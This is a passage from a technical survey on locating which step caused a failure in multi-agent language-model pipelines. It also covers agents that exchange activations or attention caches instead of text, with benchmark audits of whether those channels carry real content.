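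These tests show that the program calculates its quantities correctly in systems with known answers, but not how well it would find causes in long runs by language models, where messages depend on one another. Suppose the fraud checker reads the triage report and writes, "I agree with the approval." Calculating a Shapley share requires keeping that sentence while redrawing the triage report, which may now refuse the refund. The shares would then depend partly on how the payment agent responds to this off-policy combination. The synthetic tests don't have this problem because their two bad steps occur independently.

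### Repairing a step instead of redrawing it

Other methods replace a suspect step with a corrected version and test whether the correction would have been enough to make the run succeed. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose three small corrections to each step of a failed run. A step counts as responsible if at least one correction turns failure into success. This method produced repairs for 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%). Reruns confirmed only the 201 repairs on programming tasks. For the other 354, a model predicted the outcome.

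DoVer edits the plans and instructions that a coordinating agent sends to other agents, then runs each edited version three times. It counts a diagnosis as confirmed if at least two runs succeed. Success rates were 17.6% on tasks from Who&When, 27.5% on easier tasks of a similar kind and 49.0% on math problems. On the hardest set, two-thirds of the tests were inconclusive because agents often failed to carry out the edited instruction. In one case, DoVer instructed a web agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool to do that.

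Some edited runs succeed by chance, as some patched reruns of failed runs do, so it matters how many must succeed. Suppose an unedited rerun from some step would succeed 10% of the time, and an edit there has no effect. At least one of three edited runs would still succeed in 27% of cases, while two or more would succeed in only 3%. Even DoVer's stricter test needs a comparison with unedited reruns from the same step. Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with methods that revise the final answer or add another round at the end. Those methods rescued none of 26 failed runs, but this result doesn't show how many would have succeeded in an unedited rerun from the middle.

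*AgenTracer* also replays runs with corrected actions and injects errors, but it does so to produce labeled training data. A model with 8 billion parameters learns from these labels to find mistakes in new transcripts. The model reads a transcript without testing changes to the run, so its answers are still predictions about causes.

Repair and resampling can disagree completely about the same message. Suppose the triage agent's instructions misstate the return window, so it approves this refund every time:

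| Triage agent | Payment rate after redrawing its report | Payment rate after correcting its report |
|---|---|---|
| Approves in 20% of runs | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Approves in every run | 0.90 | 0.10 |

In the second row, resampling attributes no effect to the report, because the outcome was the same whichever report was sampled. But correcting the report would usually have prevented the payment. The developer can conclude from these two results that a retry won't help and that the instructions need changing.

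A successful repair is still weak evidence about where a problem began. Changing the payment decision to a refusal would prevent every wrongful payment, whatever happened earlier. Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could each fix the same failed run. The corrected text may also contain information the sender never had, especially if the model proposing it has information about why the run failed. CausalFlow favors the smallest successful edit, which limits this problem but doesn't rule it out.

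Some failures need several corrections at once. Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Cascade*, had an agent answer questions about proteins, corrected its false claims and reran it from the edited point. If one set of corrections failed, they tried another or a larger one. They repaired 65 of 141 failures this way. The method can show that two claims need to be corrected together, but unlike the Shapley value, it doesn't divide responsibility between them.

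### From a message to the computation behind it

None of these methods identifies the internal computation that produced a message, and neither does swapping a single message. A researcher can use the triage report's credit of 0.64 only to choose which model call to examine with activation patching.

Reading the activations of a model that judges the transcript doesn't show what happened inside the agent that made the mistake, because the judging model only reads about the mistake afterwards. It can still help locate the faulty step. On short Who&When runs, Zheng and colleagues trained probes that found the step 36.5% to 47.6% of the time, while prompting the same small models found it at most 23.8% of the time. They conclude that the models' activations contain information about the mistake that is missing from their answers, although the probes also had the advantage of training on labeled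 failures.

A causal share also does not establish who is to blame. Wang and colleagues describe DCFA as an aid to diagnosis, not a mechanism for judgment or accountability. If the triage agent followed an incorrect return policy, its report may have caused the payment, but the person who wrote the policy made the mistake.

Shapley shares can assign less blame to the less reliable agent. Suppose the triage agent wrongly approves half of such requests, the fraud checker misses only 10%, and a refund again requires both mistakes. When both occur, the triage report gets a share of 0.275 and the fraud report gets 0.675. The fraud report's share is larger because its mistake was rarer, so redrawing that report would probably have prevented the payment. A developer deciding which agent to improve may care more about the triage agent's 50% error rate.

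## What changes when models exchange activations instead of text?

Suppose the triage agent passes its activations directly to the payment agent instead of writing a report. A patch inside the triage agent can then affect the payment agent even if it wouldn't have changed a word of the report. Several research systems connect agents this way, mostly to save computation or to keep information that would be lost in text.

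### What each system sends

CIPHER, from *Let Models Speak Ciphers* (Pham, Liu and colleagues, 2023), stays closest to text. The sender calculates the probability p(i) of every token i as usual. Instead of drawing one token, it averages the tokens' embeddings e(i), the vectors that the model normally reads as input:

vector sent = sum over tokens i of p(i) · e(i)

The sender uses this average as its own next input, and the other agents later read the whole sequence of averages. At the end of a debate, the program converts each vector in the final response into the nearest token. On five reasoning datasets, CIPHER scored 0.5% to 5.0% higher than debates in text.

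If one token decides the triage agent's verdict, the unpatched agent would send 0.2 · e("allowed") + 0.8 · e("not"). Patch B from the earlier example would change this vector because it raised the probability of "allowed" to 0.49, even though the greedy message stayed the same. The vector still omits anything in the agent's activations that doesn't affect the token probabilities.

Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, send a single activation from the middle of the network. They pause the receiver at layer 26, replace the activation at its last token with the sender's activation from the same layer, and let the receiver continue. This is activation patching used for communication. In one test, the sender reads "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens" and the receiver has to name the country Alice is in. With two copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama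 model, the receiver was right 0% of the time without communication, 69% with a text message and 78% with the activation. A single model that read both prompts scored 84%.

State Delta keeps the text and adds to it. Tang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Multi-Agent Communication with State Delta Trajectory*, record how much the sender's hidden state h, its activation after a given layer, changes from one token to the next:

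change at token i = h(i) − h(i − 1)

When the receiver reads the same token in the message, the program adds this change in the sender's activation to the receiver's activation, in one to three layers. The method uses changes rather than raw states because raw states also reflect the sender's role and instructions, which could interfere with the receiver's. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on a set of college math questions was 36% with text alone, 40% with text and raw states, and 44% with text and changes. On simple knowledge questions, text with raw states scored slightly lower than text alone.

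LatentMAS, described in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), sends much more. Only the last agent writes text. Each of the others converts its final-layer vector into an input vector, feeds that back in, and repeats this for up to 80 steps. The program then places the agent's attention cache, with the keys and values from every layer, in front of the next agent's cache. Later systems, including *SkillMem* (2026) and *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), keep this arrangement.

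KVComm sends the cache from selected layers only. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) tests several of these systems, including a version of KVComm that sends the cache from 11 of 36 layers. C2C, from *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), connects different models by translating the sender's cache and merging it with the receiver's. The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) notes that the component that merges the caches needs training.

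| System | What crosses the boundary | Does the sender sample words first? | What the two models need |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIPHER | Averaged embeddings | No | The same tokenizer |
| Ramesh and Li | One activation | No | Similar activation spaces or a learned map |
| State Delta | Text and changes in hidden states | Yes | The same underlying model |
| LatentMAS | Cache from all layers | No | The same model |
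| KVComm | Cache from selected layers | No | Compatible models |
| C2C | Translated cache | No | A translator trained for the pair |

Except for State Delta, these systems remove two of the three obstacles to carrying a patch from one model to another, because the message is no longer discrete or randomly sampled. They handle the third obstacle, mismatch between the models, by using similar models or training a translator. Token positions matter less than in ordinary patching because a relayed cache is placed before the receiver's own and doesn't have to line up with it.

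### Patching at the boundary

If the refund pipeline passed caches instead of text, a researcher could patch the triage agent, pass its cache on, and read the probability of payment from the payment agent's next-token distribution. If the payment agent decides with that single token, one patched run and one unpatched run give the exact effect. In the text pipeline, 1,000 runs estimated the effect with a standard error of 0.030.

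The researcher could also test a route between particular parts of the two models. The payment agent's attention in layer 12 reads the relayed keys and values for layer 12. Replacing only these keys and values with those from the patched run shows how much of the effect passes through that layer. The researcher can't isolate a route this way when the models exchange text, because every component of the sender affects the receiver through the same words.

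Zhang and Emu, in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, define a score for this kind of test. The test starts with a message that the sender produced for another question and replaces selected parts with those of the right message. The score has the same form as the recovery score for ordinary patching, with the other question's message in place of the corrupted run and the complete right message in place of the clean run. However, their reported results compare whole messages, not individual layers or positions.

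Three difficulties remain:

- **The last agent may still sample its answer.** LatentMAS does so at a temperature of 0.6. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, this was the only source of randomness, yet the measured benefit of sending the right cache changed sign between repetitions in seven of nine combinations of model and task.
- **A mixed cache may be off-policy.** If one layer comes from a patched run and the others from an unpatched run, the sender might never produce that combination.
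- **A sender that draws nothing at random has only one message per prompt.** A researcher can't resample it until it approves the refund. Other messages have to come from a changed prompt, an intervention on the sender or a different request.

State Delta adds a second causal path alongside the text. Fixing the words of the triage report no longer blocks all of the triage agent's influence, because a patch can still change the hidden states that accompany those words. The researcher has to fix both the words and the hidden states to block the patch's effect.

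### Gradients that reach the sender

A continuous channel also lets gradients pass from one model to another. If C is the relayed cache, a is an activation in the sender and L is a score for the receiver's answer, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂a = ∂L/∂C · ∂C/∂a

Attribution patching then works across the boundary, using one backward pass to estimate how each activation in the sender affects the receiver's decision. CIPHER's averages, transferred activations, and relayed or translated caches all permit this in principle. With State Delta, the gradient can pass through the added state changes but not through the sampled words.

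In *Learning to Communicate*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use such gradients to train a system called DiffMAS. Several agents build up a shared cache, and the last one learns to produce the correct answer from it. During training, the last agent is given the correct answer's earlier tokens, so no sampling interrupts the gradient calculation. According to the method section, the gradient reaches all the agents and adapts how they write to the cache, but according to a figure caption, only the last agent's adapter (a small set of trainable weights) changes.

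Hand-overs don't shrink the gradient in the shared cache as they can in a fixed-size state that each agent overwrites. If every hand-over halves the gradient, an agent three hand-overs before the end receives at most an eighth of it. A cache that only grows avoids this decline because each agent's contribution stays directly available to the last agent. The last agent's attention may still give an early contribution little weight.

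With Qwen3-8B, DiffMAS solved 76.7% of the problems from a 2024 math competition, compared with 56.7% for LatentMAS and 50.0% for untrained agents that exchanged text. But the text agents also reached 76.7% after fine-tuning on the same data. On a set of 198 difficult science questions, DiffMAS scored 60.1%, compared with 53.5% for the fine-tuned text agents. Training through the channel may help on some tasks, but much of the improvement over untrained systems could come from ordinary fine-tuning.

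### Can one model use another model's activations?

Ramesh and Li found that activations can be useful even to a model from another family. They tested six pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on writing biographies and on grade-school math, with 100 examples of each. On biographies, transferring one activation worked better than a text debate for all six pairs. On math, it worked better for four pairs, equally well for one and worse for one. None of these transfers used a learned translation. When the sender's vector was shorter than the receiver's, it replaced part of the receiver's vector.

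Ramesh and Li trained a linear map from the smaller Llama model's activations to the larger one's, using 3,072 sentences of general text. The map improved accuracy on four of seven tasks, including law questions, where it rose from 30% to 45%. It lowered accuracy on the other three, including psychology questions, where it fell from 85% to 70%. Ramesh and Li suspect that the training sentences resembled some tasks more than others.

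The math results are hard to interpret as a transfer of knowledge. Two Qwen models that scored 20% and 35% alone scored 70% when the weaker one passed an activation to the stronger. The activation might have contained helpful information about the problem, or replacing the receiver's own activation might have changed how it responded regardless of the content. Sending an activation from a different problem would help separate these explanations.

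Findings on transferring activations for other purposes are also mixed. Cheng and colleagues cite positive results by Oozeer and colleagues and by Alan Chen and colleagues, and a negative one by Zhang and Xin in the Pythia models. In their own failed attempt, they encoded Qwen3-8B's decision as 16 vectors and placed them before the prompt of a smaller Qwen model that was checking answers. Over 200 questions, the checker fixed one more answer than it spoiled when it had no vectors, but spoiled 36 more than it fixed when it had them. Shuffled vectors and random embeddings did similar harm (a net loss of 46 answers each), so the damage came from inserting vectors at all.

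Exchanging activations can fail even when the models have identical weights. When Cheng and colleagues tried LatentMAS on Llama-3.2-3B, converting output vectors into input vectors during the thinking steps shrank them by a factor of about 83, and the model produced repeated fragments of words. Relaying a cache without the thinking steps worked normally.

### A test in which the receiver needs the message

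An improvement in accuracy doesn't show that the receiver used what the sender sent. Cheng and colleagues tested this by changing the cache on its way to the receiver and leaving everything else alone. The receiver got one of the following:

- the right cache
- a mismatched cache, which the sender had produced for another question
- a cache of zeros
- a cache of random numbers with the same mean and spread as the real one.

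The mismatched cache applies the other-example control to activations. Within each batch, the two conditions use the same caches and differ only in which question each cache is paired with, so malformed input can't explain a drop in accuracy.

They first built a task that the receiver couldn't solve alone. The sender saw four invented facts, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". The receiver saw one signal word and had to choose which of the four names went with it. For this task they added a control in which the sender read four facts of the same form that were irrelevant to the question, and they did not use random caches. They ran 500 examples three times, counted unreadable answers as wrong, and tested three systems:

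| What the receiver gets | LatentMAS | KVComm | C2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right cache | 100% | 32% | 23% |
| Mismatched cache | 11% | 23% | 23% |
| Cache with irrelevant facts | 24% | 24% | 21% |
| Zeros | 2% | 24% | 6% |
| The facts as text | 100% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

With LatentMAS on Qwen3-8B, the receiver scored 100% in every run with the right cache and 23% to 25%, about chance, with a cache of irrelevant facts. Across five models from three families, the gap was 61 to 77 points. With a mismatched cache, which held another question's facts, the receiver gave the answer that fitted those facts about 64% of the time, so it was clearly using the cache's content. When it also had the right facts as text, it scored 100% despite the mismatched cache.

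These results show that facts passed from the sender to the receiver, but not that LatentMAS's wordless thinking steps carried them. The relayed cache also includes the keys and values from the sender's prompt, which contained the facts. When Cheng and colleagues relayed only the positions from the thinking steps, accuracy fell to about 3.5% with both correct and mismatched caches. However, only about 19% of those outputs contained a readable answer, so the receiver may have failed for reasons unrelated to the missing prompt.

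KVComm transferred some of the facts, although Cheng and colleagues chose its layers using examples of the same task, which should have helped it. C2C showed no detectable transfer. Replacing its cache with zeros gave much worse results than any real cache, so the receiver reacted to the channel, but it reacted to the right facts no differently from the wrong ones. Putting the facts in ordinary sentences gave the same result. Cheng and colleagues tested only one pair of models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, with the translator that C2C's developers released, so another pair or a retrained translator could behave differently.

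### The same test on ordinary benchmarks

On standard benchmarks, the receiver can read the whole question itself. Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 500 questions from each of three benchmarks and repeated each condition five times. They later added runs with no relay at all:

| What the receiver gets | Grade-school math | Science | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right cache | 93.7% | 96.6% | 75.2% |
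| Mismatched cache | 93.7% | 97.0% | 74.8% |
| Zeros | 93.0% | 96.2% | 60.5% |
| No relay | 93.0% | 96.6% | 64.2% |
| Random numbers | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% |

The right cache raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points over a cache from another question. In medicine, replacing it with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but this drop doesn't show that the receiver used the sender's reasoning. A mismatched cache scored 10.6 points higher than no relay, and no relay scored 3.7 points higher than zeros, so those 3.7 points reflect harm from the zeros themselves. Part of the 10.6-point gap came from formatting, since 554 of 2,500 answers were unreadable without a relay, compared with 34 with the right cache.

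The results with random caches are just as easy to misread. Random caches cut accuracy almost to zero, so the receiver's output depended heavily on the cache. But the receiver did as well with a cache about the wrong question as with one about the right question. A continuous channel makes it possible to intervene on the message, but even a huge effect may show only that the receiver needs well-formed input.

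Across seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark, an equivalence test put the difference between right and mismatched caches within ±2.8 points. Cheng and colleagues chose that margin because Zou and colleagues reported an average gain of 2.8% over agents that exchange text. The gains reported for LatentMAS on these seven combinations were all smaller, ranging from −1.6 to +2.3 points, but the equivalence test's seven intervals would also fit within ±2.3 points. For a Mistral model, the test detected no benefit but could not establish equivalence after correction for multiple tests.

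### A small effect made of two larger ones

Zhang and Emu also tested LatentMAS on Qwen3 models. They compared the right message with no message and with messages from other questions, using four of these for each question and averaging the results. This splits the overall effect of communication in two:

right − none = (other − none) + (right − other)

For Qwen3-4B on grade-school math, a message about another question lowered accuracy by 6.17 percentage points, and having the right content instead recovered 5.17 of them, leaving a net loss of 1.00 point. The confidence intervals for both effects excluded zero.

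For Qwen3-8B, both parts changed sign (+1.67 = 3.96 − 2.29). On harder competition problems, the smaller model gained 15.00 points, and it kept 8.33 of those points when the messages were about other problems. That result comes from one run on 60 problems, and the interval for the other 6.67 points ran from 0.42 to 12.50.

They also tested whether a useful message has to come from another agent by having the receiver produce its own message with the same amount of computation. On grade-school math, Qwen3-4B scored 2 points lower with the sender's message than with its own, with an interval that included zero. The message's content was useful, but there was no sign that having a separate sender helped.

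### Why the two audits reach different conclusions

Cheng and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B on grade-school math allow the same split:

| Comparison, in percentage points | Cheng and colleagues | Zhang and Emu |
|---|---|---|
| Right message instead of none | −1.60 | −1.00 |
| Another question's message instead of none | −3.12 | −6.17 |
| Right message instead of another question's | +1.52 | +5.17 |

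Both audits found that the relay slightly hurt this model overall and that the right content partly made up for the harm. They differ on how large the harm and the content effect are, and on whether the content effect counts as small.

Zhang and Emu used 100 questions with three runs each, while Cheng and colleagues used 500 with five runs each. The smaller sample leaves more room for chance, though differences in questions and settings may also affect the results.

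The confidence intervals also describe different kinds of uncertainty. Zhang and Emu compare results question by question, so their intervals reflect how much the effect varies between questions. Cheng and colleagues compare the averages of five runs. Every run uses the same 500 questions and the same mismatched caches, so their interval covers only the randomness in the receiver's answers. It supports a precise claim about those questions, but a claim about math questions in general also depends on how representative they are. For the general claim, Cheng and colleagues rely on repetition across benchmarks and models. All seven Qwen3 results also stayed within the margin in a rougher analysis that also resampled questions.

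Whether two results count as equivalent also depends on the margin. Zhang and Emu treat effects below 1 point as negligible, and none of the intervals they plot for math was narrow enough to pass. Cheng and colleagues' interval for Qwen3-4B, from 1.08 to 1.96 points, passes with a margin of 2.8 but lies entirely outside a margin of 1. Their interval for Qwen3-8B on the same benchmark, from −0.98 to +0.98, would pass with either margin.

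For a causal study of the refund pipeline, these results suggest first checking what information the payment agent already has. If it reads the same request as the triage agent, a relayed cache may add little, and patching the verdict in the cache may have little effect on payment. If only the triage agent can see the customer's record, the payment agent has to rely on the relay for that information.

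### What a patchable channel costs

Relaying activations, like activation patching, requires access to the models' internals. It also restricts which models can work together. CIPHER needs a shared tokenizer and LatentMAS a shared model, while a trained translator may work poorly outside its training data. For example, Yu and colleagues found that C2C solved none of the problems from two math competitions, while Qwen3-4B alone solved 43.3% of them. They attribute C2C's failure to its training on general instructions rather than long reasoning.

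The other drawback is the loss of a readable record. Yu and colleagues describe a run in which LatentMAS had to solve a problem about rectangular boxes, but its last agent wrote at length about a tetrahedron and got the answer wrong. The earlier agents had left only caches, so a developer could not look through their messages to see which one had changed the subject, as they could in a text pipeline.

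Ramesh and Li accept this trade-off and suggest interpreting an activation by the beliefs it produces in a receiver. That could help, but the interpretation would depend on the receiver. For example, if a payment agent ignores the return policy, its beliefs would not show what information about the policy the triage agent's activations contain.

Unreadable messages also make some causal experiments harder. With text, a researcher can collect 50 triage reports that approve the refund and read them to confirm that they do. If the models exchange caches instead, the researcher would need a probe or another model to recognize an approval, and errors by that probe or model would affect the estimate.

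State Delta keeps a readable message and adds a channel that a researcher can patch. But the receiver then gets more than the text, so two runs with identical text logs can end differently because of hidden states that nobody recorded.
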